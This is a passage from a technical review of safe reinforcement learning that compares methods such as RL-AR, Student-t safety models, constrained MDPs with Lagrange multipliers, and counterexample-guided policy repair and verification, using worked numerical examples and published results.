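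They also prove a bound on how far the return (the total discounted reward) can differ from the controller's. The bound is proportional to 1 − w(s), but it is very loose. With 1,000 states, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is 10,000,000 · (1 − w(s)). Returns can't differ by more than 200 in such a problem, so the bound is informative only if w(s) exceeds 0.99998.

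The experiments give better evidence. Tian and colleagues simulated two versions of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor and a pole balancing on a cart. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes over five runs:

| Method | Glucose | Glucose, two hormones | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
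| Safe controller plus unweighted correction (RPL) | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Learner that ignores safety (SAC) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Safe learner without a model (CPO) | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| Safe learner without a model (SEditor) | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

The third row is the most useful comparison. RPL also starts from a safe policy and adds a learned correction to its actions, but no regulariser limits the correction, and RPL failed in every environment. The controller alone was as safe as RL-AR but never improved. After training, RL-AR had a higher return than the controller in all four environments and a higher return than SAC in three of them.

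Tian and colleagues also tested the offline-to-online shift directly. They trained the last three methods in a simulator built from the estimated model before deploying them in the "real" environment, which was itself a simulation with different parameters. This reduced failures, but only SEditor avoided them completely, and only on the first glucose task. Offline training alone did not reliably prevent failures, even in a simulator that included successes as well as failures.

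RL-AR's safety depends on the accuracy of its estimated model. Tian and colleagues tested this by changing two parameters of the simulated patient without updating the controller's model. RL-AR failed only when both parameters were at most 3/8 of their values in the model. Beyond that point, safety could drop abruptly. In one row of their results, the number of failures in 100 episodes rises from 4 to 100 between neighbouring settings. The controller caused all the failures because its model was wrong, and the regulariser made matters worse by giving the controller the most influence at the start. The agent could recover only after the learner had adapted enough to correct the controller's actions.

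Ji and Filieri's agent couldn't use RL-AR as it stands, because it starts with neither an estimated model nor known safety limits. Its actions are also discrete, so RL-AR couldn't average two of them, such as "left" and "up". A version for discrete actions could instead follow the safe controller with probability w.

Averaging can be risky even where it is possible. For example, if the controller steers left around a pillar and the learner steers right, both proposals are safe, but their average leads straight into the pillar.

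Two other methods also separate safety from the search for reward. *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang) lets a learner explore freely while a separate guardian changes any action that would break the rules. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues) trains a guide to explore safely in a controlled environment, such as a laboratory, before the real task is known. The guardian needs rules or data and the guide needs a controlled environment, so neither method helps an agent that first encounters danger in the real environment.

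### A belief about safety that allows for surprises

*Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hickman, Lu and Prince, 2025) uses an explicit belief about a safety function. Its example is a warehouse robot that learns from records of past missions and then finds that the obstacles have moved.

The robot has one model for the reward and one for safety. Each predicts a value for a state and action, with a variance that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Each model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts similar values for nearby points. If the settings of the Gaussian process are fixed, its variance depends on where the robot has collected data but not on what it found there, so the variance stays low in a well-explored aisle even if all the obstacles there have moved.

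Hickman and colleagues replace it with a Student-t process, which makes the same average prediction but multiplies the variance by

(ν + S − 2)/(ν + N − 2)

Here N is the number of observations, and S measures how far they deviate from the model's predictions. S is about N if the deviations are as large as predicted. The parameter ν sets how probable extreme values are under the model, and Hickman and colleagues fix it at 3. With 100 observations, the factor is 1 if S is 100 and about 3 if S is 300, so surprising data increase the robot's uncertainty.

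The Student-t distribution also has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a single extreme sensor reading distorts the model less. At ν = 3, the probability density far from the centre falls by a factor of about 625 when the distance grows fivefold, whereas the normal density falls much faster.

The robot first looks for actions with a low enough variance and a high enough predicted safety value. In the experiments, the safety value is the distance to the nearest unsafe square. Among the actions that pass both tests, the robot takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If none pass, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward overall, unless it has already recorded that action as unsafe.

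This fallback can make a more uncertain robot less careful. In the following invented example, the distance must be at least 1 and the variance at most 0.5:

| Action | Predicted distance to danger | Variance | Variance after a surprise | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −5.1 |
| right | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | −4.0 |
| down | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −5.1 |
| left | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −6.0 |

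At first, "up" and "left" pass, and the robot goes up. Surprising data then triple all the variances. No action passes any more, so the robot goes right, the most uncertain action. Hickman and colleagues accept that this fallback can cause violations, since the robot then learns where a new danger is. A more cautious designer could have the robot choose the action with the greatest predicted distance, which would still be "up".

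In their experiments, the robot crossed a grid after between two and ten unsafe squares had moved. They also corrupted 20% to 40% of the offline observations by multiplying them by 40 to 80. Averages over 45 experiments per model, with 250 episodes in each, were:

| | Student-t process | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost (1 per unsafe entry) | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Episodes that reached the goal | 91.6% | 86.1% |
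| Steps per episode | 25.2 | 37.5 |

Total cost fell by 40%. Hickman and colleagues report reductions of at least 29% for six individual experiments, but they divide each difference by the average of the two costs. As a share of the Gaussian process's cost, the smallest reduction is 25%, from 59 to 44.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from handling the shift, because the reported experiments combine moved obstacles with corrupted data, and the Student-t process should help with corrupted data even if no obstacles move. The size of the shift did matter, though. In the six individual experiments, the robot with the Student-t process had a total cost of 28 when two squares had moved and 39 when ten had, while the other robot's cost stayed between 56 and 59.

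This robot also has more information than Ji and Filieri's agent. It starts with a dataset that includes visits to unsafe squares, and it learns its distance to the nearest danger at every step, which warns it before it enters one. The dataset is the smaller obstacle, because Ji and Filieri allow their agent to start with previously recorded paths if any exist. The warning signal is harder to replace, because an agent that recognises danger only on entering it must infer how far the danger extends from a few yes-or-no answers.

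### A belief about where actions lead

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault et al., 2026) introduces SOReL, a method that learns a belief about the dynamics from offline data. This belief is a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics given those data. SOReL uses the uncertainty in its predictions to estimate how well a policy will perform before deployment.

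They developed SOReL partly because existing offline methods often depend on unreported online trials to choose their settings. Such trials can themselves cause safety violations. Ji and Filieri compared values of their trigger threshold on the frozen lake by running the agent online with each one, and the agent fell in during more than half of its episodes. Choosing k in the blending formula by trial and error would carry the same risk. SOReL chooses all its settings from the offline data, and a second method, TOReL, extends this to model-free algorithms such as Q-learning.

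The strip illustrates how a belief about the dynamics can act as a regulariser, though this example is not the algorithm of Fellows and colleagues. Suppose the agent has tried "right" at s1 six times and met each of the three outcomes twice. If it started with a uniform prior over the outcome probabilities, its belief about the probability of eventually falling in is Beta(3, 3), which has a mean of 0.5 and 95% of its mass between 0.15 and 0.85. After 60 tries with 20 of each outcome, that range narrows to 0.35 to 0.65.

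With rewards of 1 and −1, a failure probability p gives "right" a value of 1 − 2p. A cautious agent could use the upper end of the range for p:

| Tries | Upper end for p | Cautious value of "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.85 | −0.71 |
| 60 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The agent starts out pessimistic and becomes less so as evidence arrives, without anyone choosing k. Its estimate moves towards the true value of 0, whereas in the failure-only simulation it learns −1 no matter how long the log is.

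This belief fits Ji and Filieri's agent best of those described here. It needs only a prior and the transition counts that their algorithm already keeps, but it can't prevent the first fall into each hazard either.

The agent should count only real moves as evidence. The roughly 1,100 simulated episodes in an average offline phase on the frozen lake replay the same few falls and add no new evidence. If a designer counted them and set k to 1,100, the blended value on the strip would still be −0.92 after 90 online visits.

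The variance of a belief reflects the uncertainty from a small sample but not the error from treating different places as one, so the agent can be confident in a wrong probability. On the Mars map, merging joined two strips of land from which "right" takes the rover past x = 20 with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. After 1,000 moves spread evenly over the merged region, the agent would be 95% certain that the probability lies between 0.47 and 0.53, which is wrong for both strips. More data would narrow the range further around 0.5.

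An agent that underestimates a danger tries the action, sometimes falls, and corrects its belief, but one that overestimates the danger rarely tries the action, as with the hidden pass on the Mars map. With 10% random moves, the agent would need about 3,600 visits to the square to make the 90 online tries that bring the blended value up to −0.1. Failure-only simulations produce overestimates, and a strong pull towards the offline estimate makes them last longer.

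## A short dangerous route and a long safe one: when safety and reward conflict

After an offline phase, a risky action looks worse to the agent than it is, and online experience gradually corrects the estimate. This helps if the action belongs to a safe policy. But if the action brings the most reward but breaks the safety requirement, the correction leads the agent back into danger.

### When the loop converges

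Ji and Filieri's Proposition 2 covers the case where safety and reward do not conflict. If at least one reward-maximising policy satisfies the safety requirement, alternating between online and offline phases eventually converges to such a policy.

They argue that the agent keeps trying every action, because offline phases never forbid one and random exploration never stops. Q-learning needs this to converge to a policy with the highest reward. If that policy is safe, the agent's failures stop triggering offline phases, and nothing else disturbs its Q-values.

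The argument assumes that an online phase lasts long enough for learning to converge, but an agent that fails too often returns to offline practice after as few as 50 episodes. The argument still holds if the number of offline phases is finite, because Q-learning converges from any starting values and the last offline phase would only set those values. Ji and Filieri don't prove that the number is finite, but they report that the agent converged in all their experiments and that later offline phases caused only temporary fluctuations in reward.

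The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, but the paper lists a single learning rate α for each environment. The proof covers Q-values stored in a table, not a neural network, so it doesn't apply to HybridGrid or MarsRover. MarsRover is the only map where guidance lowered the reward.

Random exploration can break the bound even when the learned policy does not. Suppose the best route runs beside a drop for ten moves, and the agent picks a random direction 10% of the time. It then has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge on each move, and a 1 − 0.975¹⁰ chance, or about 22%, over all ten. At λ = 0.2 the alarm would keep going off, and more practice wouldn't help, because the agent has already learned to avoid that step. The designer would have to reduce the exploration. With 5% random moves, the chance of a fall drops to about 12%.

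False alarms are a smaller problem. The test counts all episodes since the last offline phase, so if a policy's failure probability is below λ, the observed rate eventually settles below the limit. After each false alarm, there is some chance that the test never triggers again, so the agent should have only a finite number of them. This does not hold if the failure probability is exactly λ, because the observed rate then keeps crossing the limit and triggering alarms indefinitely.

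### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short one gives a reward of 1, except on the 30% of trips that end in an accident, when the robot gets nothing. The long one always gives 0.6. The limit λ is 0.2, and there is no discounting.

| Policy | Average reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always long | 0.6 | 0 |
| Short two times in three | 0.667 | 0.2 |

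If the robot takes the short route with probability q, its average reward is 0.6 + 0.1q and its failure probability is 0.3q. The limit allows q to be at most 2/3, which gives the highest average reward within the limit, shown in the last row. If the robot must always make the same choice, the highest it can get within the limit is 0.6.

Proposition 2 doesn't apply here, because the only policy with the maximum reward is "always short", which breaks the requirement. If the long route's reward were 0.7 instead, the proposition would apply, since both routes would then have the maximum reward and one of them would be safe. Even then, the robot might not settle on one route. Its estimate for the short route would keep fluctuating around 0.7 with each accident or success, and the robot would switch to the short route whenever the estimate rose above 0.7.

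### Penalties that wear off

To see what the loop does with the original numbers, suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the robot chooses at random 10% of the time, and each offline phase has 50 simulated trips with a penalty of −1 for an accident. The figures below are averages, so they don't show random variation.

1. The robot has learned that the short route is worth 0.7, so it prefers it. It has an accident on 28.5% of its trips, which usually triggers the alarm after the first 50.
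2. The smallest counterexample is the single transition from the fork to the accident, since its probability of 0.3 already exceeds 0.2. Every simulated trip therefore ends in an accident. After 50 of them, the value of the short route has fallen from 0.7 to 0.03.
3. Back online, the robot prefers the long route and tries the short one on only 5% of its trips. Real accidents carry no penalty, so the estimate climbs back towards 0.7. It passes 0.6 after about 190 tries, or 3,800 trips in total.
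4. The robot prefers the short route again. The next alarm comes only after about 8,300 more trips, because the test also counts the 3,800 mostly safe ones. The robot then returns to step 2.

Between offline phases, the robot takes the short route on two thirds of its trips and has an accident on 20% of them. The accident rate is at this level because the alarm goes off when the failure rate since the last offline phase reaches about λ. The average reward is 0.667, the same as for the best randomised policy.

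But the robot never learns that policy. At any moment it prefers one of the two routes, and if the designer stops training at a random point, there is a 69% chance that the finished robot always takes the short one. The average also doesn't show that the accident rate was 28.5% over one stretch of 8,300 consecutive trips.

Ji and Filieri describe this kind of oscillation. They expect their method to reduce failures even here, but accept that it won't prevent the agent from eventually converging to the unsafe policy. In this example, the robot keeps switching routes as long as every alarm leads to 50 simulated accidents. It would settle on the short route if the offline phases stopped, for instance because the designer had limited their number.

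With a higher learning rate, the robot also switches routes for reasons unrelated to the alarm. At α = 0.1, two real accidents in a row lower the value of the short route from 0.7 to 0.57, which is enough to make the robot take the long route for a while.

### A penalty that lasts

Constrained MDPs are the standard way to model such conflicts, and many of the basic results come from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. For the robot, an accident has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.2.

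One approach is to charge a fixed price μ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for every unit of cost. The agent then maximises

expected reward − μ · (failure probability − λ)

The term μ · λ is the same for every policy, so it can be left out when comparing the routes. The short route is then worth 0.7 − 0.3μ and the long one 0.6, which are equal at μ = 1/3. The robot prefers the short route when the penalty μ is smaller than this and the long route when it is larger. At μ = 1/3, the full expression, including μ · λ, equals 0.6 + 0.2/3, or about 0.667, for both routes and for every mixture of them. This is also the best reward the robot can get within the limit.

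The multiplier measures the trade-off between safety and reward. Raising λ by one percentage point would let the best randomised policy earn 0.0033 more per trip.

Unlike the penalty in Ji and Filieri's simulations, this penalty also applies to real accidents. Online experience therefore keeps the value of the short route low, whereas in their loop online experience cancels the reduction made in simulation.

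Even the right penalty doesn't determine how the robot should mix the routes, because at μ = 1/3 all mixtures are equally good. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy wins equally often, including "always rock". But an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy except the even mixture. Similarly, q = 2/3 is the only mixture that remains good if the penalty can change in response to what the robot does.

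A linear program finds the mixture directly. Its variables are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state, and both the total reward and the total cost are linear in them. For the two routes the program is:

maximise 0.7 · y_short + 0.6 · y_long

subject to y_short + y_long = 1, 0.3 · y_short ≤ 0.2, and neither variable negative

The solution is y_short = 2/3. In larger problems, the probability of choosing an action in a state is that action's count divided by the total for the state. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets out the general program and solves a similar small example by hand. The program needs the transition probabilities, which Ji and Filieri's agent could estimate from its log.

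The optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, a policy with K constraints needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards. With a single safety constraint, a robot on a map with thousands of squares would need to choose its action at random in at most one of them.

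### Why Q-learning misses the mixture

Ji and Filieri's algorithm returns a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so no pair of Q-values for the two routes can make the robot take the short one two-thirds of the time. If the values differ, the robot always takes the route with the higher one, and if they are equal, its choice depends on how the program breaks ties.

Random exploration can't supply the right mixture of routes either. A robot that prefers the short route would take it two times in three if it chose at random on two thirds of its moves, but it would also act just as randomly everywhere else, including beside a drop.

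The loss is small here, 0.6 instead of 0.667, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that it can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. For example, suppose the short route failed 21% of the time and the long one gave no reward. The only safe fixed choice would then earn 0, while a randomised policy could take the short route 95% of the time and earn 0.75.

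There are also good reasons not to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random decisions are hard to explain or take responsibility for, for example in autonomous driving. The 20% risk is also an average, and a trip that is randomly assigned the short route has a 30% chance of an accident.

### What the designer can do

Ji and Filieri suggest two ways out, relaxing the requirement or limiting how often an offline phase can use the same counterexample. The designer could also make the penalty permanent, block the dangerous action, or switch to a learner that can randomise. On the two routes, leaving out exploration, the long-run results would be:

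| Option | Robot's choice | Average reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax λ to 0.35 | short | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Limit the reuse of the counterexample | short | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Permanent penalty above 1/3 | long | 0.6 | 0 |
| Block the short route | long | 0.6 | 0 |
| Randomise at the fork | short two times in three | 0.667 | 0.2 |

Relaxing λ makes sense if the harm of an accident is less than a third of the value of a successful short trip. A small increase doesn't help a robot that can't randomise, because always taking the short route remains too dangerous until λ reaches 0.3. The looser limit also applies to the whole map, so at 0.35 the robot could take the short route and still be allowed some further risk of accidents elsewhere.

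Limiting the reuse of a counterexample leads to the same route but leaves the stated limit, λ, at 0.2. Each offline phase keeps the robot mostly on the long route for about 3,800 trips, so a cap of three phases keeps it there for about 11,400. After that the robot settles on the short route, and the alarm has no effect on it. A designer who prefers this outcome should probably relax λ instead, so that the stated limit matches what the robot does.

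A permanent penalty stops the oscillation, but the designer has to choose its size without knowing the failure probabilities. Suppose the short route fails only 10% of the time. It then earns 0.9 and satisfies the requirement, so the robot should take it. With a penalty of 1, the robot does, because 0.9 − 0.1 is still more than the long route's 0.6. With a penalty of 10, the short route is worth −0.1 and the robot becomes over-cautious, as it can after too many offline phases. Any penalty between 1/3 and 3 leads to the right fixed choice in both cases.

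Blocking the action, as a shield does, gives the strongest protection but makes mistakes permanent. If the short route fails 10% of the time, there is a 2.5% chance of ten or more accidents in the first 50 trips, enough to trigger the alarm at λ = 0.2. A robot that then blocked the route would lose 0.3 per trip and never discover its mistake, whereas one with a moderate penalty would still try the route occasionally and correct its estimate. *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, which confines all learning to a safe set, acknowledges that this may limit performance.

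### What theory can now guarantee

Primal-dual methods adjust the penalty during learning, raising it when the robot fails too often and lowering it otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know the 1/3 threshold in advance, but the robot may still switch between the two routes as the penalty moves above and below it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proved that if the penalties keep adjusting, this switching satisfies the constraints over time with probability 1 and earns an average reward close to the optimum. Smaller adjustments bring the reward closer. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, which "always long" does here. But the designer can't stop adjusting the penalties and keep the current policy, because that policy may be far from optimal.

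Their solution makes the current penalty part of the agent's state and keeps updating it after training. The robot could then take the short route while its accident record was good and the long one after too many accidents. This would approximate the mixture without choosing routes at random, but the robot's actions would depend on past trips as well as its position.

Other methods save every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the safety guarantee holds only on average over the random pick, so any single saved policy may violate the constraint badly. Their method guarantees that the final policy is close to optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints.

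One paper illustrates the problem with two actions. The first brings a reward of 1, and the second satisfies a requirement. The agent must choose the second at least 70% of the time, so the best policy chooses the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. A standard primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating during 1,000 updates, whereas the paper's algorithm converged to this mixture.

Their method adds a bonus for randomness, the entropy of the policy multiplied by a small number τ. With this bonus, there is exactly one best policy for every penalty. On the two routes, the odds of choosing the short one become

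exp((0.1 − 0.3μ)/τ) to 1

At τ = 0.01, a penalty of 0.31 makes the robot favor the short route by about 2 to 1, the mixture it needs. With a penalty of 0.30, it takes the short route 73% of the time and fails on 22% of its trips. With the bonus, a small error in the penalty changes the mixture slightly, whereas without it the same error can switch the robot from one route to the other.

The number of policy updates in Lu and colleagues' fastest primal-dual version grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. They list a rate of 1/ε^10 for an earlier method that has comparable assumptions but works only for tasks of fixed length. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. Most earlier guarantees also required that the agent could start in any state. Lu and colleagues drop this requirement,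 which matters for an agent like Ji and Filieri's that always starts in the same place.

These results concern a single policy that needs no memory. According to *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular* (2025), such policies are enough for standard constrained MDPs with discounted rewards and costs, but not when temporal logic defines the objectives and constraints.

A guarantee for the final policy also doesn't limit the number of accidents during learning. Each update requires the current policy's reward and failure probability, and a robot without a model has to estimate both from real trips. Estimating the short route's failure probability to within five percentage points takes about 320 trips on that route, roughly 97 of which end in accidents.

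Vignola and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode during learning and their algorithm finds a near-optimal policy after a finite number of episodes. This guarantee depends on the prior model and safe starting policy that their method requires. Their policies assign a single action to each state, so in the two-route example, "near-optimal" would mean close to 0.6, not 0.667.

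## Counterexamples used to repair policies trained in simulation

Estimating the danger of the delivery robot's short route took about 97 real accidents. With a good simulator, those accidents can happen in software instead. In the other main use of counterexamples in reinforcement learning, an agent trains in a simulator, a search program or verifier looks for situations in which its policy fails, and the designer repairs the policy before deployment.

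Repair methods usually set a stricter safety requirement than Ji and Filieri, who tolerate violations up to a probability λ. Most aim for no violations, so a single failing run is enough to show that a policy fails the requirement.

### Searching for failures

In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) start with a policy that already earns a high reward and look for conditions under which it fails. In their simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, they vary the starting state, a mass, the pole's length and the force of each push. Each combination of settings produces one run, whose score is negative if it violates the requirement.

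Bayesian optimisation looks for the lowest score in as few runs as possible. It predicts the scores of untried settings with a Gaussian process, and the next run uses the settings p with the highest expected improvement:

EI(p) = E[max(0, f\* − f(p))]

Here f\* is the lowest score so far and f(p) is the unknown score at p. Suppose f\* is 0.5. The model predicts a score of 0.6 for settings A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.0 for settings B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both have a 16% chance of scoring below 0.5, but B could score further below it. The expected improvement is 0.042 for B and 0.008 for A, so the search tries B.

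After finding a failure, the search has to avoid finding the same one again. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta square the score, which makes the negative values around the failure positive and leaves the zeros at the edges of that region unchanged. They use the nearest zeros in each direction as the sides of a box and exclude that box from the search.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, compared this search with two simpler ones. The table gives the number of failures each found in 200 runs, averaged over 20 repetitions for the random and Bayesian searches:

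| Environment | Random search | Grid search | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 123.7 | 159 | 174.4 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 11 | 80.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 35.6 | 39 | 40.6 |
| Lunar lander | 1.7 | 3 | 40.9 |

The targeted search helps most where failures are rare, but the number of failures it finds doesn't measure how often a policy fails. The pendulum policy fails under about 1% of random settings, and the search finds 80 failures because it concentrates on dangerous settings.

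The score also has to match the requirement, and in one of the paper's examples it doesn't. The requirement is that a lunar lander below a height of 5 must have a tilt of at least −0.5. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta add (height − 5) to (tilt + 0.5) and treat a negative sum as a violation. At a height of 1 and a tilt of −0.2, the sum is −4 + 0.3 = −3.7, although this tilt is allowed. The larger of the two terms would be a correct score, because it is negative only if the height is below 5 and the tilt is below −0.5.

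### Changing the policy near the failures

For each failing run, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta find the first state where the policy's action breaks the requirement. They then train a second policy, the sub-policy, from the states just before that one. The sub-policy receives the original reward plus ten times the safety score, so it learns to avoid the failure while still pursuing the goal.

The sub-policy can't replace the original policy. On the two-legged walker it failed 145 times, compared with about 41 for the original, because it was trained only on failing runs and lacked the original's other skills. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta instead use it to correct the original through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the same algorithm that trained the original.

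A PPO policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability. Ordinary PPO compares an action's new probability with its old one and maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where r is the new probability divided by the old one, and A, the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. The clip function limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2. For a good action, raising r above 1.2 brings no further benefit, so a probability of 0.10 rises to only about 0.12 before the next round of data.

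In the repair, r is an action's probability under the policy being repaired divided by its probability under the sub-policy, and A is always 1. Suppose the sub-policy takes a corrective action with probability 0.5 and the policy being repaired takes it with probability 0.1. The ratio starts at 0.2, and raising it improves the objective until it reaches 1.2, where the action's probability is 0.6. The clipping therefore no longer keeps the policy close to its old behaviour. The change stays local mainly because the updates use only states from failing runs, though in a neural network even these updates can affect other states.

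The results compare the repaired policy with one retrained from scratch on both ordinary and failing runs, with a penalty for violations. The training steps for the repaired policy include the sub-policy but not the original training:

| Environment | Failures, original | Failures, retrained | Failures, repaired | Steps, retrained | Steps, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 174.4 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 230,000 |
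| Pendulum | 80.1 | 0 | 89 or 0 | 1,800,000 | 870,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 40.6 | 41 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 2,820,000 |
| Lunar lander | 40.9 | 5 | 0 | 1,200,000 | 420,000 |

The pendulum result is unclear. The paper's table lists 89 failures after repair, but according to its text, 200 further tests found no failures in any environment. The 89 may be a copying error, since the same number appears in that row for another policy.

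Finding no failures in 200 tests does not prove that a policy is safe. Even if the tests were random, the result would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 1.5%, which is higher than the original pendulum policy's rate of about 1%. The targeted search is a harder test, but it gives no comparable bound. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee.

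The paper concludes that the repair reduces reward only slightly, because the repaired policy visits similar states to the original. This evidence is indirect, since the paper plots rewards for the original policy and the sub-policy but not for the repaired one.

### Failures with no safe route to the goal

*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extended the method to teams of agents, such as two walkers carrying a package. It also corrected the scoring by combining conditions with minimums and maximums instead of sums.

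The main addition is a second round of repair. The first round looks for another safe route to the goal, as before. If there is none, the second round drops the goal and trains the agents only to stay safe. For example, two walkers that can't continue safely learn to stand still and balance the package.

Across three environments, the search found 437 failures, of which 45 remained after the first round of repair and ten after the second. These ten were all in a task with a robotic ant, and they began in states from which no policy could have avoided a violation.

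The second round puts safety ahead of reward when the two conflict. Gangopadhyay and colleagues prove that if the original policy was optimal, a repaired run can't earn more reward than the failing run it replaces. They also require the penalty for a violation to exceed the reward for the unsafe step. As with the delivery robot's two routes, a smaller penalty could leave the unsafe choice more attractive.

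### Training on boxes that a verifier can check

Testing can miss failures, and a neural network that reacts differently to every exact state is hard to verify. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, avoid this difficulty by changing how the policy is trained. They divide the state space into boxes, the abstract states, and give the network a box's lower and upper bounds instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box. Training then alternates with verification:

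1. The agent trains in the simulator with a standard algorithm such as DQN.
2. For each box, the program calculates where the chosen action can lead and adds a transition to every box that overlaps the result.
3. A model checker tests the requirements on this finite graph.
4. If a requirement fails, the model checker returns the boxes where it fails. The program splits them, and training resumes on the finer boxes.

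The loop adapts a standard technique from program verification, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The network may need finer distinctions to act safely, and the verifier may need them to prove that it does.

One of the test tasks is a car that has to climb out of a valley. Consider a box with positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02, where the network chooses a push of 0.001. After one time step, the new position and velocity are

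p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p)

The new position lies between 0 and 0.22 and the new velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (Jin and colleagues print −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which doesn't match their formula and would miss the fastest cars.)

The resulting box contains every state the car can reach and some it can't. For example, it includes position 0.22 with velocity −0.0015, but a car reaches 0.22 only if it starts at 0.2 with velocity 0.02, which makes its new velocity 0.0189. If the graph satisfies the requirement, so does the system described by the equations. A failure, however, may be a false alarm caused by the extra states.

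Jin and colleagues don't check whether a failure is real before splitting a box. False alarms therefore lead to extra rounds of training but don't make the final proof invalid. To limit the number of boxes, they split only the dimensions that appear in the requirement. If the car is required to eventually reach a certain position, the box above becomes two, with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2. Halving every dimension would turn one box into 2ⁿ boxes, where n is the number of dimensions.

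They tested 16 combinations of requirement and network on six control tasks. The model checker verified the policies trained on boxes in all 16. For conventionally trained policies, the existing tool Verisig 2.0 verified eight, gave no answer on two, and didn't support the requirement in the other six. Simulations found violations in only three of the eight unverified cases, so an unverified policy was not necessarily unsafe.

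The boxes had little effect on reward. In ten comparisons with conventional training, reward was higher with the boxes in four, equal in four and lower in two. Both of the lower results were on a task where the conventional policies sometimes failed to reach the target.

Verification time depends on the number of boxes but not on the size of the network. For the larger of two networks on the car task, Trainify took 29 seconds to verify that the car reaches its goal, while Verisig took 3,709 seconds for the conventional policy. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) uses the same idea to calculate which states a system can reach.

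The approach suits problems with few dimensions. With 20 intervals per dimension, the car's two dimensions give 400 boxes, and a problem with four dimensions gives 160,000. The two-legged walker whose policy Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta repaired has 24 dimensions, which would give about 10³¹ boxes.

### Repairing single boxes

Retraining after each failed check can change the policy everywhere and so create new failures. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead correct the action in individual boxes and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Their method, ReachECO, also looks for causes several steps before the violation. If a car is already going too fast to brake in time, no action in its current box helps, so the method goes back one step at a time until it finds a box where a different action prevents the crash.

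In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When Kresse and colleagues gave the method the states where failure was already unavoidable, it changed about 8% of the boxes. Fine-tuning the same type of controller with the same information also led to a proof of safety, but changed 97% of the boxes. That fine-tuning procedure differs from Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta's, but the result shows how widely training on failures can change a controller's behavior.

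In another experiment with ReachECO, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs, yet the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. The original problem may have been a rare failure that the tests missed or a false alarm caused by the verifier's approximations.

Verifiers can also supply examples for ordinary fine-tuning. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to retrain decision-tree policies. On a version of the car task, this retraining made an unsafe policy safe in 53 of 60 runs.

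### Repair with a safety critic

Repairing a policy through simulation can be slow because every candidate change needs new runs to show whether it prevents the failure. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) propose instead using a safety critic, a learned model that predicts violations.

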